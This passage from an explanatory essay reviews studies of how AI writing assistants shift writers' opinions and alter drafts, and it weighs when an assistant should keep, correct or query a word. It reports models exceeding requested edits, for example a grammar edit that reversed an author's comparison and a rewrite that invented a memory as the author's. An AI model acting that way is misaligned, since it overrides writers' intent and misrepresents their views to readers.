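Comparing the two assistants avoids most of these problems, because the researchers assigned them to writers at random. Writers with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. The two groups should have had similar interests beforehand, so the assistants very probably caused the difference. Comparisons with the unaided writers are slightly less reliable, because the researchers discarded about 9% of the unaided sessions and 17% of the assisted ones as faulty or extreme.

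But these essays include suggested sentences that the writers accepted. The random assignment therefore gives strong evidence that assistants changed what the essays were about, but less direct evidence that they changed the ideas writers came up with on their own. Bhat and colleagues describe their work as "not strictly causal".

### Opinions after the essay

The original experiment measured opinions more directly. Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 people in the United States write at least five sentences, and 500 others judged the opinion in each sentence. The odds that a sentence praised social media were 2.04 times as high for writers with the favourable assistant as for unaided writers, and the odds that a sentence criticized it were 2.0 times as high for writers with the critical assistant.

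This is partly because some people accepted suggestions in a hurry. On a scale from −1 (social media is bad for society) to 1 (good), the assistants moved the essays of people who finished in under 160 seconds by 0.38 points on average, but still moved those of people who took four to six minutes by 0.20. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and about a quarter of participants accepted no suggestions.

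In a survey afterwards, 35% of participants who had written unaided said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The critical assistant produced a shift of similar size in the other direction. Both shifts were small by the usual standards of psychology, at about a fifth of a standard deviation, and less than half as large as the shifts in the essays.

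Even when the assistant contradicted their own view, only 30% of people said its suggestions were unbalanced, and about 20% thought it had influenced their argument. The researchers had to estimate people's earlier views by asking about them at the end, and the assistants had slightly influenced those answers too.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including four of the five researchers from the 2023 study, ran two further experiments with 2,582 participants, according to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Those who received GPT-3.5 suggestions favouring testing ended up almost half a point closer to that view, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words.

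The second experiment measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote, which fixed the main weakness of the 2023 survey. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with suggestions from GPT-4. Their opinions shifted towards the side the suggestions favoured, while unaided writers' opinions didn't change.

The researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," researcher Mor Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

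### Is it really anchoring?

In the experiments, opinions shifted even among people who accepted none of the assistant's suggestions, so a default effect can't be the whole explanation. These people had chosen to refuse, so they may have differed from the other participants. But they were probably more likely than others to disagree with the assistant, which would have made a shift towards its view harder to find.

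Persuasion is harder to rule out. In their first experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues gave a third group a fixed list of the model's arguments before they wrote. The list changed opinions less than the inline suggestions did, so the arguments alone don't account for the full effect. Jakesch and colleagues also found that their assistants influenced essays from the first sentence, without the gradual increase they would expect if the arguments were persuading people over time.

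The list is also a problem for a simple anchoring explanation. People read it before they started writing, so if being first were what mattered, it should have influenced them at least as much as suggestions that arrived mid-essay. Seeing an idea while writing seems to make it more influential. Writers may come to believe what they find themselves writing, adjust their opinions to match it, or have one side's arguments freshest in mind when they reach the survey. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to separate these possibilities.

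Qin, Yang and colleagues (*Timing Matters*, 2025) tested more directly whether it matters if writers use the model before or after thinking of their own ideas. They asked 60 people for ideas to support a claim about health. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, while the others had to write three ideas of their own first. The group that used GPT-4 from the start produced ideas that overlapped more with the model's. Anchoring predicts this, but some of the difference would appear even without anchoring, because the other group's first three ideas couldn't have come from the model.

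The failed warnings resemble Tversky and Kahneman's result with the wheel because in both cases people moved towards a source they had reason to discount. The resemblance is limited because a biased source, unlike a random number, can still offer a good argument. A closer test would give writers suggestions that carry no information, such as a randomly chosen adjective, and check whether their own next choice moved towards the suggestion.

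"Anchoring" therefore fairly describes the outcome, since people's opinions end up closer to the suggestions they saw, but none of these studies establishes that anchoring causes the shift.

### Opinionated assistants and ordinary ones

The researchers deliberately gave their assistants a strong slant and used models that developers have since replaced. A current model might write more convincing suggestions or adapt sooner to what the writer believes. Most ordinary assistants also aren't told to take a side on fracking, so we can't infer much about everyday use from the size of these shifts.

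An ordinary assistant does consistently suggest the likely version, whatever the subject. The experiments didn't test whether this draws unformed ideas towards common ones, but they make it plausible. The nearest evidence comes from the study of Indian and American writers. People who had to name a favourite festival mostly kept their own choice when the model suggested Christmas, though their descriptions became more generic. They already knew their answer, like the reviewers who kept their ideas but changed their wording.

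In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) used AI text without a deliberate slant. They had 47 people respond to a short story by O. Henry and scored every response for similarity to the same AI text. They included the responses of people who hadn't seen it to measure how much overlap arises by coincidence. People who saw a complete AI answer wrote responses closer to it in wording and sentiment, but not consistently closer in meaning. Such a small study could easily have missed a change in meaning.

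### When a writer prefers the assistant's idea

Someone might object that a writer loses nothing by freely adopting a better idea. Suppose she is stuck after "the grief was", the assistant suggests "on a timetable", and she is delighted because this is what she had been trying to think of. Calling that an override would be wrong, since the assistant replaced nothing she intended. Writers have always taken ideas from friends, editors and books. One participant in *Reactive Writers* was glad of suggestions about misinformation and hate speech, topics they said they wouldn't have thought of alone.

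Steering isn't always harmful, but the objection depends on the writer having chosen freely and the idea being better. Her agreement alone doesn't establish either. To find an idea better, she has to compare it with something, and if she only asks whether she agrees, she may have nothing to compare it with.

The random assignment also gives reason for doubt, because similar groups of people moved in opposite directions depending on which assistant they got. If they had adopted ideas only after weighing them against the alternatives, the choice of assistant should have mattered less. Each writer may still have responded reasonably to the arguments she saw, but most thought their assistant was balanced and so mistook a one-sided selection for a fair one.

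Writers may be happy with AI text that changes how their opinions come across in ways they don't want. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 1,501 people in Britain write paragraphs about political proposals and then edit an AI version of each until it reflected their opinion. The writers preferred the AI version in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it expressed their opinion better than their own paragraph did. Because they could compare the two texts, their preference deserves more weight than the quick acceptance of an autocomplete suggestion. Yet readers found the AI versions more politically extreme, a change that most writers said they wouldn't want. A general warning about such changes didn't alter the writers' preference. They may have accepted the change because the prose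 was clearer, or been unable to see it in their own paragraph.

People will also defend a choice they never made. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI answers and explain why. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. They failed to report the swap 91% of the time, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. The texts were unfamiliar and meant little to the participants, and people would probably notice more often if someone swapped their own writing. Still, a writer's sincere explanation of why she likes an idea doesn't prove that she chose it over another.

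In a better study, the writer would note her idea, however rough, before seeing any suggestion. After finishing the piece, she would choose between her original idea and the assistant's, shown side by side without labels and developed equally well. If she still preferred the assistant's idea a week later, that would be good evidence that she had adopted it freely. If she went back to her own, or said she had forgotten it and wished she hadn't, the suggestion probably displaced something she wanted. Giving other writers the opposite suggestion would show whether people adopt whichever idea they are shown.

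Writing the note might change the result, because an idea is harder to lose once it is written down. Naaman told Science News that he now turns to AI only after recording his own thoughts, for much the same reason. Researchers could test this by asking only half the writers for a note, then comparing how often each group ends up with the assistant's idea.

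## What happens when an assistant edits a finished draft

A finished draft records a writer's idea much more fully than a note she makes before opening the assistant. It shows what she had decided to say and how she worded it, so readers can compare it with the edited version to look for places where the assistant overrode her choices. But the draft also contains slips and passages she would change on a second reading, so it records her intentions imperfectly. The most useful comparison is therefore between her draft, the assistant's edit and her own revision.

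### Eighty-six essays, revised by their authors and by three models

Two of these texts come from *ArgRewrite V.2* (Kashefi, Afrin and colleagues, 2022), a collection of essays by 86 people, most of them university students. Each wrote an opinion piece for or against self-driving cars, received an expert's list of its strengths and weaknesses, and revised it. The first drafts averaged 516 words and the second drafts 568.

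Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) added the third text in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. They gave the first drafts and the expert feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model (version 3.5 in some parts of the paper and 4.5 in others). The essay writers had worked in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so no chatbot had influenced their drafts or revisions.

Each model revised every essay under five instructions, labeled general, minimal, grammar, completion and expansion. The label "minimal" is misleading. The paper describes these edits as necessary corrections only, but the prompt in its appendix is "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count," which a model could follow while changing every sentence. The instruction to revise the essay for grammar is a fairer test of whether a model can leave a text alone.

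The researchers measured changes in vocabulary with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares how often each word appears in two texts. It is 0 when both texts use the same words in the same proportions, and it rises as those proportions differ more. The essay writers' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.476, and GPT-5 mini's scored nearly three times as high as the writers', with many essays above 0.7. Under the "minimal" prompt, the three models' revisions averaged between 0.57 and 0.62.

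The models also changed the kinds of words in the essays. The essay writers' own revisions typically changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than 5%. The models' general revisions used 57 to 90% more adjectives and 40 to 60% fewer pronouns. With the "minimal" prompt, adjectives still rose by 40 to 87% and pronouns fell by 31 to 56%. Many of the missing pronouns were probably "I" and "my", since the edited essays relied less on personal experience, but the count also includes words such as "it" and "they".

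Abdulhai and colleagues then looked at the direction of the changes. They converted each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. They plotted the embeddings in two dimensions and drew an arrow from each first draft to its revision. The arrows for human revisions were short and pointed in many directions, while those for model revisions were longer, pointed much the same way, and ended in a region that contained no human essays.

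The arrows' shared direction means that the edits made the essays more alike. Heavy rewording alone would have produced long arrows pointing in scattered directions. The researchers suspect that training on human preferences is partly responsible, which would fit typicality bias, but they didn't test this. Nothing suggests that the companies intended to make the essays more alike, though *Deceptive Patterns of Intelligent and Interactive Writing Assistants* (Benharrak, Zindulka and Buschek, 2024) describes how a provider could deliberately slip an opinion into a text that someone had asked it to improve.

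### A grammar edit that reversed a comparison

One author concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. These sentences contain no grammatical errors, but in its grammar edit Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and that America is not ready "until we can implement them efficiently".

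The edit swapped the two sides of the comparison, which reversed the author's view that the disadvantages were at least as great as the advantages. It also removed "perhaps", making a tentative judgement firm. Adding "until" changed the question from whether the country should adopt these cars to when. Elsewhere, the model added that tension would last until production costs fell, which the author hadn't said.

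The result doesn't make sense, because it gives weak drawbacks as a reason for not being ready. An attentive author might at least notice the problem. If the model had also changed "not ready" to "ready", the paragraph would have read smoothly and the override would have been harder to catch.

Another essay shows why the author's own revision is useful. The first draft opens with a crash that injured friends of the author's roommate, weighs both sides, and ends with the author wary of self-driving cars and unwilling to buy one. The second draft opposed them more clearly and strongly, arguing that society should not popularize them because they would make travellers less mindful, destroy jobs and cope badly with weather. GPT-5 mini's general revision also took a clearer position than the first draft, but in favour of the technology. It kept the refusal to buy a self-driving car but declared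 support for "continued development and careful integration", and it dropped the author's remark that driving is calming and enjoyable.

### How much of this did the feedback cause?

The experts' feedback asked for more than light edits. In one example, the expert tells the writer that the essay's stance is unclear, its ideas are out of order and it lacks a rebuttal. A model that receives this feedback with a request to revise for grammar has conflicting instructions. Kashefi and colleagues classified 1,627 sentence-level changes that the writers made between the first and second drafts, and 997 of them affected content rather than wording, spelling or organization.

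Abdulhai and colleagues also ran the models without the feedback, which helps to separate the feedback's effect from changes the models make anyway. The table shows how far, on average, two of the models moved the essays' embeddings. The researchers used a different embedding program for each pair of rows, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Instruction | Model | With feedback | Without feedback |
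|---|---|---|---|
| Revise for grammar | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.033 | 0.012 |
| Revise for grammar | GPT-5 mini | 0.042 | 0.013 |
| Rewrite at a similar length | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.312 | 0.347 |
| Rewrite at a similar length | GPT-5 mini | 0.294 | 0.240 |

For grammar edits, removing the feedback cut the shift by about two thirds, so most of the shift came from the models acting on the experts' advice. For rewrites, the feedback made no consistent difference. Changes in vocabulary under the rewrite prompt also averaged about 0.6 with or without feedback. But the 31 to 56% drop in pronouns seems to come from the runs with feedback, and the chart for the runs without it covers a much narrower range.

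The paper's claim that models alter meaning even when asked only to correct grammar therefore needs qualifying. On this measure, a plain request to correct grammar changed the essays very little, but a plain request to rewrite changed them a lot, and the experts did not cause that change.

Embedding distance is only a rough measure of how much the meaning changed, though. Swapping "perks" and "cons" reverses an argument but leaves the topic and most of the words the same, so it may barely move the embedding. A more formal tone could move it further without changing any claim. The small distances for plain grammar edits therefore don't prove that those edits were faithful.

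The experiment also used small, inexpensive models that developers have since replaced, and every essay was about self-driving cars. Models may tend to express the same position on that subject, such as cautious support with regulation, and vary more on others. The effect could be much larger or smaller for a memoir or a letter.

### What disappears first

The same kinds of phrase keep disappearing in the several essays that the paper's appendix prints in full, though no study has ranked kinds of content by how quickly editing removes them. The table compares passages from two first drafts with their writers' revisions and GPT-5 mini's grammar edits.

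| First draft | Author's revision | GPT-5 mini's grammar edit |
|---|---|---|
| Not having to pay attention "is cool", but dying "is not" | Unchanged | It "sounds appealing", but dying "is not" |
| The main cause is "you guessed it" distracted driving | Unchanged | The aside is gone |
| Car insurance "may eventually fade" | Adds that it "would become irrelevant" | Insurance models and premiums "would likely change" |
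| Traffic incidents "could eventually cease" | Unchanged | Self-driving cars could "substantially reduce" crashes |
| Self-driving cars will be "more of a hindrance to society than a help" | Unchanged | They are "likely" to be so "in the near term" |

The authors had just reread these passages alongside an expert's criticism and kept or strengthened every one, which is good evidence that they meant what they wrote.

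Few people writing about self-driving cars would go as far as the conclusions in the last three rows. In each case, the model kept the subject but replaced the claim with one that more people would accept. This is especially clear in the insurance forecast, where GPT-5 mini, under the completion prompt, contradicted the author by writing that insurance models "will evolve rather than disappear".

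Claude Haiku removed "perhaps" from a tentative conclusion, while GPT-5 mini added "likely" and "in the near term" to a blunt one. Both edits changed how strongly the author committed to a claim, but a test that only counted missing hedges would miss the second.

An assistant can easily lose odd images and jokes because the argument works without them. One author wrote that self-driving cars sound like something out of *Back to the Future*. Gemini's expansion kept the idea of futuristic fiction but deleted the reference to the film. Indian writers also described food and festivals more generically when they had inline suggestions.

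Anecdotes sometimes survived in altered form. All five of GPT-5 mini's versions of the essay about the crash still open with it. But the "minimal" version adds that the accident "has haunted me", and the expanded one adds a memory of "laughing, distracted, in a rush", as if the author had been in the car. Inventing a memory may be worse than cutting the story, since readers will take the invention as the author's testimony.

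Some of the edits are defensible. The assignment asked for precise wording, and an editor might well object to "cool" in a newspaper. GPT-5 mini also changed a claim about the main cause of traffic deaths so that it covered only "many" of them, which is safer. An author who had asked only for a grammar check might still welcome either change as a suggestion.

### Neutral essays about money and happiness

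Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write without AI and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, to use however they liked. Of those 55, 28 used it little or not at all to generate text, and 27 relied on it heavily.

GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than among people without AI. As a hypothetical example, if 40% of the unaided essays had been neutral, about 68% of the heavy users' essays would have been.

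The researchers assigned access to the model at random, but people chose how heavily to use it. Those with no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let it write the essay, and might have written neutral essays without it. A randomized comparison would include all 55 people with access and the 45 without. The 68.9% figure leaves out the 28 lighter users, so it shows an association but can't establish that the model made anyone more neutral.

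Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than unaided writers did, but they were about as satisfied. Lighter users' ratings resembled those of unaided writers. These comparisons have the same self-selection problem.

The trial is also weak evidence about editing, because many heavy users had no finished draft. One participant asked the model to reach a conclusion and then write a one-line closer, so the model had little stated opinion to preserve. This may help explain why the trial appears to conflict with Röttger and colleagues, whose readers found AI versions of political paragraphs more extreme. Their writers had already stated an opinion, which the model could exaggerate.

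A third part of the paper covers peer reviews at an AI conference. Reviews that a detector classed as AI-written gave papers an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for human ones, and commented less on clarity. We can't tell from these figures whether the model changed the reviewers' judgement, because nobody knows what they would have written without it.

### Overcorrection in grammar correction

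Researchers who build grammar correctors distinguish minimal editing, which fixes errors and leaves everything else alone, from fluency editing, which may also reword a sentence to make it read better. They call changing text that was already correct overcorrection. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) reports that language models systematically overcorrect when the prompt just tells them to correct grammatical errors, swapping synonyms, polishing the style and rephrasing clauses.

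According to *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025), standard tests of minimal editing treat a wrong change as worse than a missed error. They give more weight to precision (P), the share of an assistant's changes that are right, than to recall (R), the share of errors it fixes. The usual score is:

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

Suppose a text has ten errors. One assistant fixes nine and makes nine needless changes, so its precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.9 and its score is 0.55. Another fixes only five but changes nothing else, and scores 0.83. Most writers with unusual intentions would probably prefer the second assistant too, since they can spot a leftover typo more easily than notice that the assistant removed an idea.

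Asking a model to be careful isn't always enough. *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) showed a model an overcorrected and an undercorrected version of each sentence, marked the differences, and told it to avoid both faults, but its performance got worse. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* suggests that simple prompts fail partly because they state a goal without specifying which edits are allowed.

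*Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) describes a remedy that needs no training. The software uses one model to generate several corrections of the same sentence and keeps only the edits that recur often enough. This removes changes that the model makes only occasionally. It offers less protection to a phrase like "the grief was punctual", because a model that gives "palpable" a high probability could make the same substitution nearly every time, and the edit would then be kept.

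The standard tests also use essays by people learning English. They show that models needlessly change correct sentences, but most of those sentences are ordinary. The tests therefore don't establish how often a corrector changes a strange phrase that a skilled writer chose on purpose, and that rate could well be higher.

### Small changes inside a large rewrite

When an assistant rewrites a whole paragraph, a changed qualifier becomes harder to spot, even for software instructed to check for it. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, took 80 passages written by language models and altered one word or phrase in each to change how strong, frequent or exact a claim was. In one passage, "roughly 1.5 percent water" became "exactly 1.5 percent". Four models judged whether the altered passage kept the original meaning. They did this once with nothing else changed, once after Gemma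 4 31B had reworded everything around the altered sentence, and once more on the reworded version with a checklist of things to examine, such as qualifications, frequency and certainty.

The correct answer was always no. The table shows how often each judge wrongly approved the passage.

| Judge | Only the planted change | Surroundings reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
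| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

The judges sometimes detected the change. One rewrite said people "always", instead of "often", mistake familiarity for understanding. DeepSeek called the shift "minor" in its explanation and approved the rewrite, but it rejected the same text when given the checklist.

Kaliutau planted these changes, so the percentages don't show how often a model makes them by itself. In a smaller check, Gemma had instructions to keep every fact and qualification, but 20 of the 24 rewrites that Kaliutau reviewed contained a possible change of meaning beyond the planted one. The sample is small and "possible" is a loose standard, but the result suggests that models newer than those of 2025 still change meaning when they rewrite.

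An assistant that checks its own rewrite before showing it could make the same errors as the judges. If it checks only whether the overall meaning survived, it may approve the version without "perhaps".

### Losses over repeated edits

People often send the same document back to an assistant many times. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested how damage accumulates over repeated edits, using tasks that a second instruction can undo. For example, a model splits a set of accounts into separate files by category, then merges them into one file in order of date. A perfect model would return the original document, so any difference from it counts as damage.

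The researchers ran 19 models through ten such pairs, or 20 edits, on documents from 52 fields including recipes, fiction and computer code. After two edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored 94 to 97% for similarity to the original. After 20, they scored 81%, 73% and 72%. The average across all 19 models was about 50%. When the researchers extended the series to 100 edits, GPT-5.4 fell below 60%.

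About 80% of the damage came from sudden failures, in which a model that had returned a nearly perfect document for many rounds lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single round. A writer who checks the first few edits and finds them faithful could therefore trust the assistant just before it does serious harm. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest more often kept it but introduced errors, which are harder to notice. Models also did worse on prose than on code.

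Reorganizing a document differs from polishing it, so these figures don't measure how much of an essay 20 rounds of polishing would destroy. The best models were also improving fast. GPT-4o, from November 2024, scored 15% on the same test, and GPT-5.4, from March 2026, scored 72%.

Reversible tasks don't capture another problem with polishing, which is that repeated passes can remove an unusual phrase even when each pass will probably keep it. Suppose each pass has a 95% chance of keeping "the grief was punctual". If the passes are independent, the phrase has only a 36% chance of surviving 20 of them. In practice, a phrase that has survived several passes may be safer than that. But once a pass has changed it to "the grief was palpable", the sentence looks ordinary, and nothing in the edited text shows a later pass what was replaced. The writer can avoid this by starting each new edit from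 her own draft instead of the assistant's last version.

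## When to keep, correct, offer or ask

When an assistant finds an unlikely word, it can keep the word, correct it, offer an alternative beside it or ask the writer what she meant. Choosing the more likely reading ignores how much harm each possible error would do. A leftover typo is a small embarrassment, but changing "punctual" to "palpable" without telling the writer can remove the point of a sentence.

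### A rule based on expected cost

Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes a way to make such choices. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the software can start an action. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft program that read the email a person had open and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked her, or opened her calendar and filled in an appointment.

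LookOut chose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. If p is the probability that the person wants the service, then:

expected utility of acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

The formulas for doing nothing and for asking have the same form. For a writing assistant, let p be the probability that a word is a slip. It is simpler here to count costs, with zero for the right choice. Say that leaving a slip costs 1, overwriting an intended word costs 20, and asking costs 0.3 whatever the answer. These figures are invented. The expected costs are:

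- keep: p × 1
- correct: (1 − p) × 20
- ask: 0.3

Keeping the word is better than asking when p is below 0.3. Correcting it is better than asking when 20 × (1 − p) is below 0.3, which means p must be above 0.985. Between these thresholds, the assistant should ask. If it can't ask, it should keep the word when p is below 20/21 (about 0.952), where p = 20 × (1 − p), and correct it when p is higher.

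The table applies these costs to the earlier examples. In the last row, the assistant believes the writer is unreliable enough to type "punctual" once in a thousand attempts at "palpable".

| Typed word | Chance of a slip | Keep | Correct | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| form (for "from") | 0.990 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.30 | Correct |
| punctual | 0.002 | 0.002 | 19.96 | 0.30 | Keep |
| punctual, unreliable writer | 0.67 | 0.67 | 6.6 | 0.30 | Ask |

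In the last row, the assistant's best guess is that the word is a slip, but correcting it would do about ten times as much harm as leaving it.

The rule needs accurate probabilities, especially near the upper threshold. If an assistant gives its corrections a 99% chance of being right but only 95% of them are, the average penalty per correction is 1, more than three times the penalty for a question. Horvitz explains LookOut's design but doesn't compare it with a program that follows a simpler rule, so the case for the method rests on decision theory. An assistant with badly chosen penalties could follow the method perfectly and still annoy its users.

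### Offers and leading questions

An offer leaves the text alone and shows an alternative that the writer can ignore. Suppose glancing at an offer carries a penalty of 0.1, leaving a real slip unfixed carries a penalty of 1, and the writer overlooks a fifth of the offers that would have fixed a real slip. If p is the probability of a slip, the expected penalty for an offer is 0.1 + 0.2p. This is lower than the 0.3 penalty for a question unless p is 1, when the two are equal.

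That calculation assumes that offers never steer anyone. Let s be the chance that the writer takes the alternative although she meant her own word. This adds 20 × s × (1 − p) to the expected loss. Because a wrong word does so much harm in this case, an s of just 1% brings the total to 0.3 for every value of p, the same as asking. If s is higher, asking is better.

A question can steer the writer by suggesting a word, as an offer does. "Did you mean 'palpable'?" suggests one, whereas "Is 'punctual' the word you want?" asks only about the word she wrote. The leading question is quicker to answer if she made a slip, and it does little harm with "form" and "from", because nobody who meant "form" will be tempted by "from". The open question is safer when both words make sense and the choice between them affects the meaning.

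Timing also affects how disruptive an offer or question is. Horvitz found that people preferred to spend more time on longer emails before accepting help with scheduling, though not in direct proportion to length, so LookOut delayed its offers. A writing assistant that waits until the end of a paragraph interrupts less, and by then it may have read "It came at six", which makes a question about "punctual" unnecessary. It can't wait as long if the writer is about to press Send.

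### How the costs change with the setting

A loss of 20 is reasonable for a wrong change that the writer never sees. If a phone underlines each replacement and lets her undo it with a tap, most wrong corrections do far less harm. If undoing a wrong correction counts as a loss of 0.5 and she notices nine in ten, the average loss is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 20, or 2.45, and the threshold for correcting falls from 0.985 to about 0.88.

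The one change in ten that she misses accounts for 2 of that 2.45. Marking changes more clearly could therefore help a lot, while a faster undo button would hardly help. If she noticed only half of the changes, the 2.45 would become 10.25 and the threshold would rise back to 0.97. Noticing a change also requires understanding it, and someone writing in a second language may see that a word has changed without knowing that the new one means something else.

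Genre affects the penalties for both mistakes. In a job application, leaving a slip might carry a penalty of 10 instead of 1. The assistant should then keep a word only if the chance of a slip is below 0.03. The threshold for correcting stays at 0.985, because the choice between correcting and asking doesn't depend on the penalty for leaving a slip. So in a formal document the assistant should ask more often but not make more silent corrections. In a poem, strange words are more often deliberate and losing one does more damage, so the assistant should keep more of them. In a quick chat message, a question may be more trouble than the typo. If the penalty for asking is above about 0.95, asking is never the best choice, and the assistant should use the single threshold of 0.952 to choose between keeping and correcting.

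How much an assistant should change also depends on what the writer asked for. A writer who asks for punctuation fixes probably doesn't want new adjectives, even better ones. If she asks for a full rewrite, she expects new wording, so replacing a word does less harm, but reversing a claim or dropping a "perhaps" is just as serious. An assistant unsure what the writer is arguing in a paragraph would do better to ask one question about that than ten about individual words.

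Names are a clear case for keeping what the writer typed. Suppose a woman called Nour signs an email and her phone changes the signature to "Hour". The N and H keys are next to each other and "hour" is a far more common word, so letters and word frequencies alone give some reason to suspect a typo. But people rarely misspell their own names, and getting a name wrong can be insulting as well as confusing. The phone also has better evidence, such as her email address, her contacts and the last time she rejected the same change. A corrector that doesn't use this evidence will repeat the error in email after email, and people with common names like Emma won't notice the problem because it doesn't happen to them.

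### People who speak through a device

Some people who can't rely on their own speech use a device that reads aloud what they type. Many choose letters with their eyes or a single switch, which is slow, so the devices often predict words and phrases.

Good predictions help these users more than they help fast typists, but wrong replacements also do more harm. Retyping a word uses up the effort that the prediction was meant to save, and once the device has spoken a sentence, the listener takes it as the user's own. Questions also take effort, because the user has to make another selection to answer each one. If wrongly overwriting a word is 40 times as bad as leaving an error in place, and answering a question is 1.5 times as bad, the device should never ask, and it should change a word only when the change is more than 97.6% likely to be right. Doubtful words are also safer to leave alone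 because a listener can often work out what a misspelled word was meant to be.

In *"The less I type, the better"* (2023), Valencia, Cave and colleagues asked twelve people who use communication devices to try phrases that a language model generated to extend short replies, answer questions about their lives and ask for help. The participants thought the phrases could save time and effort, but wanted them to reflect their own style and preferences. A trial with twelve people is better evidence of what users value than of how often a device would lead them to say something they didn't mean. One design that fits their answers would show a few complete phrases and always include an option to speak exactly what the user typed.

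### What the AI companies tell their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents that describe how their models should interpret requests. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, says Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, so giving only one could be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want radical changes, so substantially editing its content would be too liberal.

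In another of Anthropic's examples, a user asks Claude to fix one bug and Claude notices others. Claude should point them out but not necessarily fix them. If it disagrees with how the user wants something done, it can object but should still try to do it the user's way. For prose, this would mean that an assistant asked to check grammar can mention a doubtful claim but should not change it. Claude Haiku's grammar edit that reversed an author's comparison of "perks" and "cons" would break this rule, though Anthropic released that model before it published this version of the document.

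The instruction that Claude look for "the most plausible interpretation" of what people want is more ambiguous for unusual intentions. It could mean the interpretation that is most plausible for people in general, in which case Claude would rely on the prior. It could also mean the most plausible interpretation given everything this person has written, which is close to the noisy-channel rule and would protect "punctual". The second reading fits the document better, since Claude is supposed to consider the goals and unstated standards behind a particular request.

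OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. It is now based on five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and use judgement where instructions don't cover the situation. In editing, the judgement that lets an assistant catch a serious error outside the request could also lead it to improve a claim that the writer wanted left alone.

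Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection, "consider context carefully", explains how earlier conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's view of what someone intends. Such evidence could count against a writer who tries something new, as with Smart Compose's personal settings. OpenAI also removed most of the detailed style rules. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that style should now depend more on users' preferences, which gives a model less reason to tidy every text in the same way.

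Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version of the spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have "overdetermined answers", so they don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. A strange phrase in an otherwise routine edit is a difficult case because respect for the writer's wording can conflict with concern for her readers.

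Neither company promises that its models behave as described. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Askell and colleagues give a similar warning about Claude.

### Interfaces that make overriding less likely

Designers can also change the drawbacks of a suggestion by choosing whether it enters the draft before or after the writer approves it. In *Suggestion Lists vs. Continuous Generation*, Lehmann, Markert and colleagues (2022) had 18 people use their phones to write birthday emails and short pieces about a holiday with help from GPT-2. In one version, the model offered three phrases, and the writer could tap one to add it. In another, the model added a word per second until the writer stopped it. The table compares both with ordinary typing.

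| Measure | Typing alone | Three suggestions | Continuous text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average backspaces per text | 46 | 40 | 188 |
| Average seconds per text, without waiting for the model | 146 | 189 | 212 |
| Felt like the author (median, 1 to 5) | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Felt that the method influenced the wording (median, 1 to 5) | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Ignoring a phrase in a list took much less work than deleting one from the draft. People also felt more like the author with the list, but they felt that both versions influenced their wording. For the birthday email, 14 of the 18 people preferred typing without AI, mostly because they could include personal information more easily or had more control. A current model would write better phrases than GPT-2, but the writer would still have to supply details such as what a friend did at last year's party.

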